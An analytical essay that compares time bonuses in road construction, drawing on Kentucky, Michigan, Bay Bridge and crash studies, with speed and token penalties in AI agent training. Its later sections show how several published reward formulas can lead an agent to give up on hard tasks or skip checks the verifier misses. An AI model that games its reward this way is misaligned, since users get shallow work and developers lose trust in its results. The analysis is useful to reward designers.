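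Other differences help the developer. Unlike a contractor, an agent that has no information about the length penalty can't work out which check is worth skipping on a particular job. Developers can also run the same task a thousand times, with and without the penalty, and count how often the agent tests its work, which a road agency can't do with a bridge. They can usually keep a full record of the commands an agent ran, so they can see a missing check even when the finished code passes every test. If they find that the penalty has done harm, they can change it and retrain the model before anyone relies on it.

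## Measured quality of roads built under time bonuses

If time bonuses draw effort away from careful work, roads built under them should be worse than similar roads built without them. A Kentucky study found little difference, and a Michigan study estimated that the roads with incentives would last almost six years longer. Both studies are small, and neither assigned the bonuses at random.

### Asphalt tests in Kentucky

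Kentucky tests asphalt as contractors lay it and raises or lowers their pay according to the results. Rister and Wang (2004), in *Evaluation of Current Incentive/Disincentive Procedures in Construction*, used those records to compare 26 projects with time incentives to 25 without. The incentives were substantial. On 32 projects between 1999 and 2002, the state paid $10.9 million in time bonuses and collected only $21,500 in late charges.

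Pay depended on four properties of the asphalt. Asphalt content is the share of sticky binder in the mix, which should match the contractor's recipe. Air voids are the air pockets left in a sample of the mix after compaction, with a target of 4%. Voids in the mineral aggregate are the spaces between the stones, which must be large enough to hold the binder. Density is measured on cores drilled from the finished road and depends on how well the crew compacted it. The table gives the share of samples that fell in the state's penalty range.

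| Property | Projects with time incentives | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt content | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Air voids | 10.9% | 9.7% |
| Voids in the mineral aggregate | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Density | 18.6% | 13.5% |

Haste would probably show first in the density, which depends on the crew rolling the asphalt enough times before it cools. The other three properties depend mainly on the mix. Rister and Wang treat the density gap as minor because the averages were almost the same, at 93.07% and 93.17% of the maximum, and they note that with thousands of samples, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. But roads with similar average densities can have different numbers of weak spots, and samples in the penalty range were more than a third more common on the projects with time incentives.

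It's hard to tell whether the bonuses caused this. The 9,567 density samples came from only 51 projects, and samples from one project share a crew, an asphalt plant and often weather, so a few badly run projects could account for the whole gap. The state's database also mixes cores from the lanes with cores from the joints between them, which are harder to compact. The project list describes ten of the 26 time-incentive jobs as widening work, compared with four of the 25 others, so the two groups may have had different shares of joint cores.

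The results look better for time incentives when each project counts once. Of the 26 projects with time incentives, 21 (about 80%) earned a net bonus for material quality, compared with 14 of the 25 without them (56%). If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

Project size may explain part of the difference. The time-incentive projects averaged about 250 density samples each, twice as many as the others. Good and bad results tend to even out on a large job, so a contractor whose asphalt is slightly better than required is more likely to earn a net bonus. Also, five of the projects without time incentives had no net bonus or deduction. Leaving those five out raises the share with a net bonus from 56% to 70%.

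Kentucky also pays for smoothness, and contractors earned nearly the same rate with and without time incentives. They averaged 108.5% of the standard rate on 20 projects with time incentives and 107.5% on 15 without.

Rister and Wang conclude that quality isn't suffering under time bonuses. That seems reasonable for the mix and the smoothness of the surface, but less certain for compaction. The closeness of the results is somewhat surprising, because the largest time bonus was $5.3 million and the largest material bonus was $95,000. So the material bonuses alone probably didn't keep quality up. Rister and Wang wanted a long-term study of what poor material costs over the life of a road. It was too early for one in 2004, because almost none of the state's roads built with this type of asphalt had reached their first major repair.

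### How long Michigan's roads last

Michigan had the records to follow roads for longer. In *Evaluating the Financial Cost and Impact on Long-Term Pavement Performance*, a study for the state's transportation department, El-Gafy (2014) identified 110 projects with time incentives and looked for similar projects without them. He needed at least three years of condition data for each road, which left 15 matched pairs. The estimated pavement life averaged 18.3 years with incentives and 12.6 without.

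The estimates rely on Michigan's distress index, a score that rises as a road surface deteriorates. The state treats a road as having reached the end of its life when the index reaches 50. El-Gafy had a score for every tenth of a mile from 1997 to 2011 and averaged them over each project. Most of the roads hadn't come near 50 by then, so he fitted a curve to each project's scores,

$$DI(t) = at^2 + bt + c$$

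where $t$ is the number of years since construction, and solved for the year in which the curve reaches 50.

Take the pair with the largest gap. For an incentive project on I-96 that went out to bid in 2005, the curve is

$$DI(t) = 0.0571t^2 - 0.3063t + 0.451$$

which reaches 50 after about 32 years. The last readings were from 2011, when the road was at most six years old and the curve was still below 1. El-Gafy's estimate therefore extends six years of almost no damage over another quarter of a century. The matching road got an estimated life of 10.6 years.

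El-Gafy warns that this method overestimates how long roads last, because real roads deteriorate faster as they age. The error is probably largest for the roads with the longest estimates, and most of those had incentives, so the gap of 5.7 years is likely too big. He instead fitted one curve to the yearly averages of the incentive projects and another to those of the other projects. The curve for incentive projects reached 50 at about 13 years, and the other reached it at about 10.

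The Michigan Department of Transportation's *Evaluation of MDOT's Methodologies for both Quantifying Pavement Distress and Modeling Pavement* describes a project, completed in August 2025, that reviewed the index and how the state predicts pavement life. The department has used it since the early 1990s to plan repairs and budgets, but says the index requires complicated data.

### How firm the Michigan result is

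El-Gafy reports the difference as statistically significant, with $p = 0.05$. His test statistic of 2.067 for 15 pairs gives a $p$ of about 0.058, just above the usual cutoff. The uncertainty about the size of the gap matters more, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to almost 12 years. The road with incentives had the longer estimated life in 11 of the 15 pairs, though in one of those the difference was only a tenth of a year.

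Some pairs are also doubtful. One comparison road had a distress score of 31.8 in the year the work was done, which put it well over halfway to the end of its life. Its estimated life is 4.1 years, against 21.3 for its match. Leaving out this pair reduces the average gap to 4.9 years and raises $p$ to about 0.11, and leaving out the I-96 pair instead has much the same effect. Two other comparison roads have exactly the same curve, which looks like a copying error. Four of the 15 incentive projects were bridge jobs, where the condition of the road surface may be a poor measure of the main work. Without those four, the gap stays at 5.6 years, but $p$ rises to about 0.08.

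Luck could also have affected the results through the choice of matches. A resurfacing job on US-131 had ten possible matches, and El-Gafy chose among candidates according to what data were available. He compared this job with one project for schedule, another for cost and a third for pavement life.

Even if the roads with incentives last longer, speed may not be the reason. In 11 of the 15 pairs, the incentive was lane rental, which doesn't necessarily reward an early finish. Those 11 roads had an average estimated life of 17.2 years, against 12.6 for their matches, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.21$). The gap is not much smaller than in the full sample, so the weaker result is partly due to having fewer pairs.

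El-Gafy also compared schedules in a wider sample of 41 pairs. On average, the projects without incentives took about 10% less time than their contracts allowed, and those with incentives took 17% more. One lane rental project, which overran by 961%, accounts for the lateness. Without it, the incentive projects finished about 6% early, which is still no better than the others.

This means that the roads in the 15 pairs may not have been built quickly. The incentives may still have sped up the work, since the state may have set tighter deadlines on the projects that had them. El-Gafy cites an earlier department evaluation of 26 projects from 1998 and 1999, in which paving jobs with early-completion incentives took 19% less time than similar jobs without them.

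The study's appendices give the final schedule for nine of the 15 incentive projects. Three finished early, three on time and three late. Two of the early finishers have estimated lives about two years shorter than those of their matches. The third has a much longer estimated life than its match, but that match is one of the two roads with identical curves. Five of the 15 projects ended with a net charge instead of a bonus, although one charge was only $12.

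El-Gafy also required both projects in a pair to have the same type of quality pay adjustment. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result applies to time incentives added to contracts that already reward good materials or a smooth surface. A contract that paid only for speed could have a different effect. The study is some evidence that Michigan's incentives did not greatly shorten pavement life, but it gives little reason to think that building faster makes a road last longer.

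### What agencies have noticed

Most agencies don't believe that time incentives have hurt the quality of their roads. *Results for the E-mail Interview Form*, an appendix to the report by Fick and colleagues, shows that five of 32 agencies had seen quality deficiencies that they blamed on acceleration. Minnesota's department said that some of its field staff believed quality was lower on A+B and lane rental projects, but it called this anecdotal. Fick and colleagues also interviewed 42 people from agencies and contractors, who on average saw no effect on quality, although the contractors' field staff were more doubtful. An earlier survey that Rister and Wang cite contacted 39 states, none of which felt that quality had suffered.

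Opinions like these are useful for ruling out obvious failures. If roads built under time bonuses regularly broke up within a year or two, more than five agencies would presumably have noticed. Opinions are less useful for detecting a modest loss of pavement life, since an engineer would have to remember how a road was built ten years earlier and compare it with similar roads. The agencies were also judging a method they had chosen and mostly planned to keep using.

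Many of the bonuses seem to have been easy to earn, which may also help explain why so little harm was observed. Of 17 agencies that answered a question about payments, 13 said that at least three-quarters of their incentive projects over the previous two years had earned the maximum bonus. In Michigan, El-Gafy found that contracts with a lump-sum bonus for opening the road by a set date paid an average of $729,000 out of a possible $737,000. Some of those contractors may have worked much harder for the money, but a bonus that almost everyone collects in full suggests that the deadlines had slack.

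Florida's experience supports this explanation. According to Rister and Wang, the state based its deadlines on the pace of an average contractor, so a good contractor could finish early with few or no extra resources. Florida then cut its contract times by 20% without causing major delays. A 1999 state evaluation, summarised by El-Gafy, analysed cost and schedule on 16 completed incentive projects and surveyed 13 people. The contractors thought the incentives had shortened the work, most of the consultants did not, and the state's engineers were divided. The evaluation helps to show how hard the bonuses pushed contractors, but evidence about how the finished roads held up is still missing.

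A contractor that earns its bonus by using slack in the schedule does not need to hurry the paving, so the road should be about as good as it would have been without the bonus. Finding no difference in quality on such projects is good news for the agencies that ran them, but it is weak evidence about bonuses large enough to require night shifts and rushed work. California's A+B contracts had much shorter schedules and would be a better test if someone tracked the condition of the finished roads.

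### Which projects get a time bonus

All of these comparisons are subject to selection bias. Agencies choose which projects get a time incentive, and the features they choose on can also affect how well the road turns out. According to Bajari and Lewis, the design engineer in California usually recommended A+B bidding based on the project's size and the delay it would cause. Kentucky's researchers recommended time incentives for urgent jobs with heavy traffic, short durations, clean plans and little chance of changes during construction. Clean plans make good work easier with or without a bonus.

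It isn't clear how closely agencies follow that last piece of advice. Fick and colleagues' interviewees disagreed that designs on incentive projects have fewer errors and omissions, and this was one of the statements they rejected most firmly.

The contractors who win A+B contracts may also differ from those who win standard ones. Any contractor in California with the right licence and a bond could bid on either kind, but A+B scoring favours firms that can save days cheaply. Bajari and Lewis suggest that this ability depends on things like experience with tight schedules and good relationships with suppliers. Firms with those advantages may also build better roads. If so, comparing finished roads would make the bonus look better for quality than it is.

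Inspection is probably the biggest difference between jobs with time incentives and ordinary jobs. In the agency survey, 70% said time incentives affected their staffing needs during construction, and many responded with overtime, extra staff or consultants. The interviewees, from both agencies and contractors, strongly agreed that these jobs need experienced people. One set of recommendations in the appendix includes a resident engineer and two project managers for each A+B job, with one manager on the day shift and one on the night shift. If haste lowers quality but the extra staff catch the mistakes, the finished roads could look no different from those built at an ordinary pace.

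Selection can also make time incentives look worse than they are. Agencies use them on busy roads, and heavy traffic wears a surface out sooner. Crews on those roads may have to work at night or in short closures even without a bonus, which makes good compaction harder. El-Gafy matched projects by freeway status, type of work and type of pavement, but not by traffic or contractor. A busy freeway could therefore be paired with a quiet one, and the averages do not show which group this favoured.

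A road agency that offers a bonus will usually send its better engineers as well, so it mainly needs to know how roads turn out with both the bonus and the extra inspection. The existing comparisons are some help with that, but much less help to anyone who wants to pay for speed without also paying for more inspection, because hardly any of the evidence comes from projects run that way.

An agency could separate the two effects by listing suitable projects, offering a time bonus on half of them by lottery, and staffing all of them alike. It would then need to measure the roads for at least ten years. Without a lottery, it could at least record the traffic, contractor and hours of inspection on each project, so that later researchers could compare roads that were similar except for the bonus. El-Gafy spent much of his study identifying which projects had incentives, because neither of the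 state's two project databases recorded this directly.

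## Hidden defects and safety on accelerated road projects

The Kentucky and Michigan comparisons relied on asphalt samples and ratings of the road surface. If haste mainly causes defects that neither would reveal, roads built under time bonuses could be worse than those comparisons suggest. Haste could also cause injuries during the work, which the finished road would not show.

### Faults that acceptance tests miss

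Cores show how well a crew compacted the asphalt only at the spots where the agency drills. Suppose 5% of a stretch is too loose and the agency takes 10 cores at random. The chance that all 10 miss the loose patches is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and with 30 cores it is still 21%. If the paving machine moves faster and the contractor doesn't add rollers, some patches get fewer roller passes before the asphalt cools. Air and water then get in, and those patches can start to crumble years before the rest of the road.

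Concrete can pass its strength tests even if the crew loaded it too early. Inspectors crush separate samples, which show how strong the mix can get but never carry the loads placed on the deck. If a crew puts heavy equipment on a new deck too soon, the deck can crack and then go on hardening around the cracks, while the samples reach full strength. Salt water seeps into the cracks and rusts the steel bars inside, and it may be ten years before anyone notices. An agency can guard against this by testing samples stored beside the deck before it allows any load, but then the contractor has to wait for the result.

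A weld can crack after it has passed inspection. Moisture on the steel or in the welding materials puts hydrogen into the molten metal, and the hydrogen can crack the weld hours or days after it cools. Welders reduce the risk by drying their materials and heating the steel first, which takes time. Inspectors also have to wait for any cracks to form before they test the weld, and then aim the ultrasound in the right direction. A crack reflects sound best when the beam hits it squarely, so a scan for flaws that run along a weld can miss a crack that runs across it.

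Drainage is hard to check once the road is built because the pipes and gravel lie under it. A hurried crew may crush a pipe with a roller or lay it with too little slope, then cover it before an inspector arrives. The new surface can still be smooth enough to earn a full smoothness bonus. Water collects underneath and softens the ground, and the road sinks after a few wet winters. Paying for a camera inspection of the pipes would reveal many of these faults.

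In most of these cases, the contractor saves time by skipping a wait, and the finished road may not show it. Another strength test would be less useful than a record of times, such as the hour the deck first carried a load and the hour the inspector scanned each weld.

### What the crews notice

The people who did the work are the most likely to know about hidden defects. Fick and colleagues' interviewees rated how time incentives affect quality, and a National Academies appendix breaks down their ratings by job. Agency staff and contractors' managers saw no effect on average, while most of the contractors' field staff saw slight harm.

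Fick and colleagues suggest that agency staff and managers define quality differently from field staff. Agency staff and managers judge it almost entirely by whether the work meets the specification. Field staff have their own reputations attached to the project, and they know about blemishes that an untrained eye would miss. This seems reasonable, but the blemishes Fick and colleagues have in mind meet the specification and may only affect how the work looks, like a rough patch on a concrete barrier, which doesn't shorten the life of the road.

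Only four of the interviewees were contractors' field staff, so "most" may mean three people. Two of the four said that time incentives had a harmful effect on construction time, and only one other interviewee said the same. The four may have disliked the incentives in general or misread the form, but as a group they said that incentives considerably benefited innovation. The 18 agency field staff also worked on site and saw no harm to quality on average, although an inspector may not be there when a crew covers a pipe. An anonymous survey asking a few hundred foremen about specific faults, such as early loading, would give much better evidence.

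### Cracked welds on the Bay Bridge

The new eastern span of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge opened in 2013, ten years late and about $5 billion over budget. The main contractor, a joint venture of American Bridge and Fluor, hired the Shanghai firm ZPMC to make the steel deck and tower. CBS News' *Caltrans Overrode Worries About Bay Bridge* (2014) summarises an investigation by the Sacramento Bee, which found that Caltrans wanted ZPMC because it expected the firm to work faster and save $250 million. ZPMC had never built a bridge. Caltrans eventually paid the firm millions to work faster, and its officials approved welds that didn't meet the code rather than risk delays. The payments may have led to the bad welds.

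The California Senate Transportation & Housing Committee's *The San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge* (2014) draws on interviews with engineers and managers to report on the project's delays and costs. In May 2007, the main contractor's quality manager in Shanghai wrote a nine-page letter listing welds that were too large or too small, steel that was too cold for welding, and unapproved repairs. Inspectors found cracks running across the welds in early 2008. In May 2009, the committee overseeing the project approved $45 million to accelerate the work. That payment can't have caused the first cracks, although it may have affected later welds.

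It also differed from an ordinary early-completion bonus. The Senate inquiry concluded that the extra money often went to contractors who were already missing their deadlines, and that it often only shortened the delay. Another change order, for $185 million, dealt with late steel from China. According to Bay Crossings' *Bay Bridge Project Rings in New Year With Good News*, the first deck sections shipped more than a year behind schedule.

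A contractor that expects to be paid for catching up has less reason to keep to the original schedule. Gary Purcell, then Caltrans's resident engineer, recalled a dinner with the main contractor in 2006 at which Steve Heminger, head of the regional transportation commission, said he had $1 billion for contingencies. Purcell said he and his colleagues "all cringed". Heminger remembers the figure as $900 million, and says he was willing to trade some of it for time under the right circumstances.

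The schedule seems to have affected the inspections more than the welding. James Merrill, who led Caltrans's outside inspectors, said his team found hundreds of cracks, though the contract allowed none. He said his supervisors at Caltrans called him "too rigorous". His team normally reported to a Caltrans testing branch separate from construction. In May 2009, the month of the $45 million payment, executives told the team to report to the construction managers instead. Caltrans later let his firm's contract lapse. John Kinsey, an inspector who stayed on under the next firm, said he believed at times that "schedule was trumping quality".

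Douglas Coe, a Caltrans engineer in Shanghai, said he insisted that managers issue a written change order if cracks were to stay, and Caltrans issued one. That was change order 89, and the $45 million order was number 108, which suggests that Caltrans accepted the cracks before it agreed to that payment. The record supports a link between the schedule and the accepted flaws, though mostly through testimony that the managers dispute. It doesn't show that paying for speed caused the flaws. In AI training, the closest parallel would be a developer who loosens the verifier because too few rollouts pass.

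The managers gave a different account. Peter Siegenthaler, who ran construction for Caltrans, blamed much of the delay on Merrill's team, which he said refused to stay late to approve repairs. Heminger argued that every steel deck has cracks, and that engineers have to judge which ones are likely to grow or inspection and repair would never end. The Independent Institute quotes him as saying that managers "traded money for time" but "never once traded quality for time". In C+S Engineer's *Caltrans responds to State Senate Bay Bridge report*, the department's director says that outside experts investigated many of the concerns and that Caltrans resolved them.

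There was also good reason to hurry, because the old span was vulnerable to earthquakes and the region needed a bridge that would still work after one. The California State Auditor's *Toll Bridge Seismic Retrofit Program* (2018) confirms that the oversight committee prioritized timely completion over possible savings until the new span opened.

### How sound the welds are

The Senate inquiry made no findings on the quality of the welds. In a later inquiry, the Highway Patrol interviewed more than 50 witnesses but, according to Claims Journal (2014), didn't investigate the construction either. Nobody in the Senate inquiry called the bridge unsafe. Even two engineers who say Caltrans suppressed their concerns agree that it is safe (Los Angeles Times, *Two engineers who had concerns say new Bay Bridge span is safe*, 2014). The dispute is about how long the bridge will last. Most of the critics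 expected parts of it to need retrofitting, and many of the engineers thought the official 150-year estimate was too high.

The main technical defence comes from Anziano, Maroney and colleagues (2011), in *Project Team Response to QA/QC Expert Panel Recommendations*. They trace the cracks partly to excess hydrogen and report that crews removed every crack that inspectors rejected, then repaired the weld. A new welding wire and gas mixture, which ZPMC fully adopted on 29 November 2010, effectively eliminated the problem. Inspectors had checked between 50% and nearly 100% of the earlier welds that caused the most concern, more than the contract required. A panel of four welding experts accepted these conclusions.

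The evidence has two weaknesses. The authors include several of the managers the critics accused, and all four experts already worked for organisations involved in the project. The new process also came after ten of the 14 sections of each roadway had left Shanghai, so the quality of those sections depends on whether inspectors found the cracks in time.

This is why the critics cared so much about the inspection method. Kinsey and others wanted more use of Scanning Pattern D, an ultrasonic scan for cracks that run across a weld. Kinsey said inspectors used it on only some repairs. Heminger said the contract didn't require it, and the critics replied that the contract incorporated a welding code that did. The California Senate Transportation & Housing Committee recommended that an independent party test the welds, with credible critics present. Such a test would be more informative than more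 interviews.

### The anchor rods

The bridge's steel anchor rods are a clearer example of a hidden defect, although no time bonus seems to have been involved. Hydrogen had made the steel brittle, and more than 30 of the rods broke in March 2013 after workers tightened them.

Merrill's team had visited the factory in 2008 and found that the rods didn't stretch properly and that the nuts weren't hard enough. The team's records show that the main contractor received the rods "too late to allow normal release procedures". Merrill said a later inspection found that rods had gone to the site without test results, because the factory was due to finish them only days before installation. Caltrans accepted them as they were. Merrill said he asked for more tests and was told to stop bringing it up. He named Tony Anziano, the program manager, as one of the people involved, which Anziano denied.

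According to KTVU's *$15M withheld from Bay Bridge contractor for faulty anchor rods*, the repairs cost $24 million, and the oversight committee withheld $8 million from the main contractor to recover part of that cost. The Senate inquiry suggests that the missing tests would have revealed the problem, but they might have missed it, because an ordinary strength test lasts minutes and a brittle rod can hold a load for days before it breaks. Even so, the inspectors had already found other faults in the rods, which was a good reason to delay installation and test further.

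The rods would probably have been a much worse problem if they had broken after five years instead of within days. Caltrans found the defect because tightening the rods put them under heavy load before the bridge opened. A loose patch of asphalt or a badly laid drain doesn't get a similar test before a road opens.

### Risks to workers

One of the statements Fick and colleagues' interviewees agreed with most strongly was that contractors work longer hours on projects with time incentives. At the MacArthur Maze, Myers used 12-hour shifts. Tired people make more mistakes, and at night they also work in poorer light, close to drivers who may be tired too.

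Finishing early does little to offset this added risk for the crew, because the job still takes about as many hours of work. Suppose 20 people build a road in ten weeks at 40 hours a week, or 8,000 hours in total. At 60 hours a week they finish in under seven weeks but still work 8,000 hours. If fatigue makes each hour 25% more dangerous, the job causes 25% more injuries. The contractor can lower the risk by saving time in ways that reduce work near traffic, as Myers did when he had the Maze's concrete beam cast elsewhere.

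The National Academies appendix cites a 1987 publication that reported eight times as many work-related accidents on a project with a time incentive as on one without. Fick and colleagues doubt that this is typical because agencies have kept using the incentives. Their argument is weak, since an agency could do so without ever comparing injury rates. The figure is also weak evidence because it seems to compare only two projects, and could reflect as few as eight accidents on one and one on the other.

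The interviewees disagreed that contractors compromise safety more often on projects with time incentives, and this was among the statements they rejected most firmly. All four of the contractors' field staff placed the effect on the harmful side of the scale, but the form offered both 1 and −1 as neutral answers, so they may have meant that there was no effect. Two practices might help protect safety on these projects: the interviewees said that contractors plan them better, and Fick and colleagues found that contractors assign their most experienced people to them. Injury counts would be better evidence than opinions, and contractors could report them for each project along with the hours worked.

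### Risks to drivers

Drivers have more to gain from an early finish, because they face the roadworks for fewer days. The Federal Highway Administration advises agencies to consider traffic safety when they set the daily amount of a bonus. California's winning A+B bidders promised schedules that averaged 59.5% of the engineer's estimate. On schedules that short, the number of extra crashes the roadworks caused per day could rise by up to 68% before drivers were worse off overall.

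*Programmatic Examination of Missouri Incentive/Disincentive Contracts for Mitigating Work Zone Traffic Impacts* (Sun, Mackley and Edara, 2013) covers 20 projects from 2008 to 2011. It estimates that each dollar of bonus saved road users about $5.30 in delays, vehicle costs and crashes. This is good evidence that the bonuses were worth paying, but weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers calculated the crash costs from published data. If accelerated roadworks are more dangerous per day than ordinary ones, this calculation could miss it.

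In *Transportation Construction Work-Zone Safety Impact on Time-Related Incentive Contracting Projects*, Pyeon and Kim (2017) mapped California crash records from 2002 to 2011 onto 19 projects with time incentives and 13 without, and counted the crashes on each highway within half a mile of the work. The table gives the average number of crashes per project.

| | Before the work | During | After |
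|---|---|---|---|
| Projects with time incentives | 4.3 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Other projects | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Pyeon and Kim found no statistically significant change in crashes during construction, either at sites with incentives or at sites without them, and concluded that the incentives had no adverse effect on safety. The data are too limited to show that. Crashes rose by 31% during the work at the sites with incentives and by 9% at the others. The sites varied so much that the test could have detected an increase at the incentive sites only if crashes there had more than doubled on average. The projects included a $181,900 surface treatment and a $215 million earthquake retrofit. Comparing each site only with itself would have removed much of this variation.

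The period the counts cover is also unclear. The totals include fractions of a crash, so they are presumably rates, such as crashes per month. If so, the proportional increase was more than three times as large at the sites with incentives, which would outweigh the benefit of a 40% shorter schedule. But chance could easily explain a gap of this size in so small a sample, so reading it as evidence of harm would be a mistake. Pyeon and Kim estimate that they covered about a tenth of California's incentive projects, so a much larger study should be possible.

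## How speed and token use enter an agent's reward

A road agency can base the price of each day of construction on what the roadworks cost drivers. A developer who wants a faster agent has to decide how much reward to deduct, what to deduct it for (tokens, tool calls, turns or minutes), and whether to deduct it from failed rollouts too. Some of these designs let an agent raise its reward by giving up, and nearly all let it do so by skipping a check that doesn't affect the verifier's result.

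### A flat price per token

The simplest design deducts the same amount for every token. Let $V$ be 1 if the rollout passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, let $n$ be the number of tokens in thousands, and let $c$ be the charge per thousand. The reward is

$$R = V - cn$$

Suppose a full attempt at a task takes 100,000 tokens and succeeds 30% of the time. The agent could instead read the request, spend 5,000 tokens and stop. A full attempt earns $0.3 - 100c$ on average and quitting earns $-5c$, so quitting wins when

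$$95c > 0.3 \qquad\text{or}\qquad c > 0.0032 \text{ (approximately)}$$

At that penalty rate, a successful attempt would still earn 0.68, so the developer might consider the penalty mild. On a harder task of the same length, with a 5% chance of success, quitting becomes the better choice at a rate of about 0.0005. Using the same rate for all tasks therefore leads the agent to give up on the hardest ones first.

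A user may well prefer a quick admission of failure to a long attempt with a 5% chance of success. Quitting does more harm in training, because the agent learns to solve a hard task from the attempts that happen to succeed. Comparing rollouts within a group adds to the problem. If eight rollouts each have a 5% chance of success, all eight fail about two-thirds of the time. When that happens, their rewards differ only because of their lengths, so the update favours the shortest failure.

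Some developers still use plain deductions. *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, sets the reward at

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}$$

where $R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how well the agent's tool calls match a reference solution, $R_{\text{state}}$ compares the final database with the correct one, and $P_{\text{length}}$ penalises long sequences of calls. A failed attempt can earn partial credit for the calls it got right, which gives the agent some reason to keep trying.

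There is some evidence that penalizing slowness too early in training causes trouble in practice. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast bug-detection model. According to Cognition, one of the two companies behind it, training for capability and low latency together from the start made the model collapse into shallow but fast behaviour. The developers instead trained for capability first and added the latency penalty afterwards. Shallow work isn't quite the same as quitting, but the incentive is similar, because while a model still fails most of its tasks, extra effort increases the penalty and seldom earns any reward.

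A developer can also penalize an agent for stopping too soon. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), an agent gets −0.1 if it exits before making a minimum number of tool calls, 0 if it runs out of time and 1 if it passes the verifier. The developers tuned the minimum to suppress rollouts that "give up" before verifying the solution. The penalty makes an immediate exit worse than a failed attempt, although an agent could presumably reach the minimum with a few pointless calls.

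### Charging only the rollouts that pass

A success-gated penalty is a length penalty that applies only to rollouts the verifier has passed. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, use one to train a small coding agent at Microsoft Research. A successful rollout with $n$ tokens earns

$$R(n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \le N \\ 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N) & \text{if } n > N \end{cases}$$

The first $N$ tokens carry no penalty, and each doubling of length after that lowers the reward by the same amount. With $N$ at 10,000 and $\alpha$ at 0.1 (values chosen for illustration), a successful run earns 0.93 at 20,000 tokens, 0.86 at 40,000 and 0.79 at 80,000. A failed run earns 0 at any length. A correct solution that hits a limit on turns, time or context earns 0.5.

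Under this rule, the agent in the quitting example gains nothing by stopping, because quitting earns 0 and a full attempt has a 30% chance of earning a positive reward. This holds only while the deduction stays below 1. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a success that used more than 7.4 times the free allowance would score below a failure, and quitting could again be the better choice.

Kim and colleagues added the penalty in the third of five training rounds, because the agent's reasoning kept getting longer and training was becoming expensive. On a fixed set of 500 tasks, its average output fell from 16,300 tokens to 13,200 in that round, while its success rate rose from 53.4% to 58.3%. Output then grew to 19,300 tokens by the fifth round, which also allowed twice as many turns. The penalty seems to have slowed the growth without stopping it, but it may not explain all of the change, because each round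 also brought new tasks.

Length penalties of this kind became common in 2025, when developers used them to shorten models' reasoning on maths problems. One method, ThinkPrune, cut off any answer that exceeded a token limit, which was lowered in stages from 4,000 to 3,000 and then 2,000. In *HMPO*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an adapted version on a newer model and found that it shortened answers by 64% but lowered average accuracy by 7.2 percentage points.

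Their own method sets a different budget for each problem. It takes the median length $b$ of the correct rollouts in a group and multiplies an accuracy reward (1 or 0) by a token reward:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} \times R_{\text{token}}, \qquad R_{\text{token}} = \begin{cases} \min\left(1,\ \cos\dfrac{\pi n}{2b} + \lambda\right) & \text{if correct and } n < b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With their choice of $\lambda = 0.8$, a correct rollout earns the full reward up to about 87% of the median length. The reward then falls to 0.8 just below the median and drops to zero at the median. So at least half of the correct rollouts in every group earn the same reward as a failure. If only one rollout in a group is correct, its own length is the median, so it earns zero and the model learns nothing from its first success on a hard problem.

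The budget also tightens automatically as training continues, because shorter answers lower the median. Zheng and colleagues therefore stop training early. On a 9-billion-parameter model, the version they chose, from step 16, used 46% fewer tokens than the original and was 0.02 points less accurate on average. Accuracy on a maths competition dropped sharply after step 20. Their evaluation covers only questions that the model answers in a single turn, and they warn that the budget may be too tight for agents, which have to plan tool calls and recover from failed actions.

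The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more cautious design called Toggle, which builds on budgets in Kimi's earlier reports. In half of the training, a rollout with ordinary reward $r$ earns

$$\tilde{r} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \bar{r} < \theta \ \text{ or } \ n \le \text{budget} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the model's average success on that problem. The budget has no effect until the model solves the problem often enough to reach the threshold $\theta$. In the other half of the training there is no budget at all, because models trained under rigid budgets tended to keep their reasoning short even when a hard problem needed more. The budget comes from the lengths of correct answers at the start of training and then stays fixed, so it doesn't tighten like the median. Toggle cut output by 25 to 30% with a negligible effect on performance.

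None of these gates stops the reward from discouraging checks that the verifier doesn't detect. For example, two rollouts might both pass, one using 12,000 tokens and the other 20,000 because the agent also wrote extra tests. Under the FrogNano formula with the values above, the shorter rollout earns 0.98 and the longer one 0.93, so the update favours skipping the tests. Under HMPO, if these are the only correct rollouts in the group, the median is 16,000 tokens, so the shorter rollout earns 1 and the longer one earns 0, the same reward as a broken program.

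When the whole job fits inside the free allowance, the agent loses no reward for including the check. With $N$ at 20,000, both rollouts would earn 1. FrogNano's penalty covers the agent's reasoning, messages and tool calls but leaves out the text that tools return. Running an existing set of tests therefore adds only a short command to the penalized total, however long the resulting log, while writing new tests adds thousands of tokens.

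### Composer's curved penalty

Cursor's coding agents have to handle both quick edits and jobs that take hundreds of tool calls. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a penalty that rises steeply at first and then flattens:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

The input $x$ is a weighted sum of thinking tokens, tokens in tool calls, tokens in tool outputs, tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The constants $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 2$ as an illustration, the formula simplifies to

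$$C(x) = \frac{(1+x)^{-1} - 1}{-1} = \frac{x}{1+x}$$

| Effort so far ($x$) | Total penalty | Cost of one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.050 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.002 |

The total penalty always stays below 1, so an agent that has already done 19 units of work can lose less than 0.05 more by continuing. The slope of the curve is $1/(1+x)^2$, so extra effort at $x = 9$ adds only a hundredth as much to the penalty as it does at the start.

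The other designs are similar to this one. Setting $q = 0$ gives the flat price, $C(x) = x$. As $q$ approaches 1, the formula becomes $\ln(1+kx)/k$, a logarithm much like FrogNano's. For any $q$ above 1, the penalty has an upper limit of $1/(k(q-1))$.

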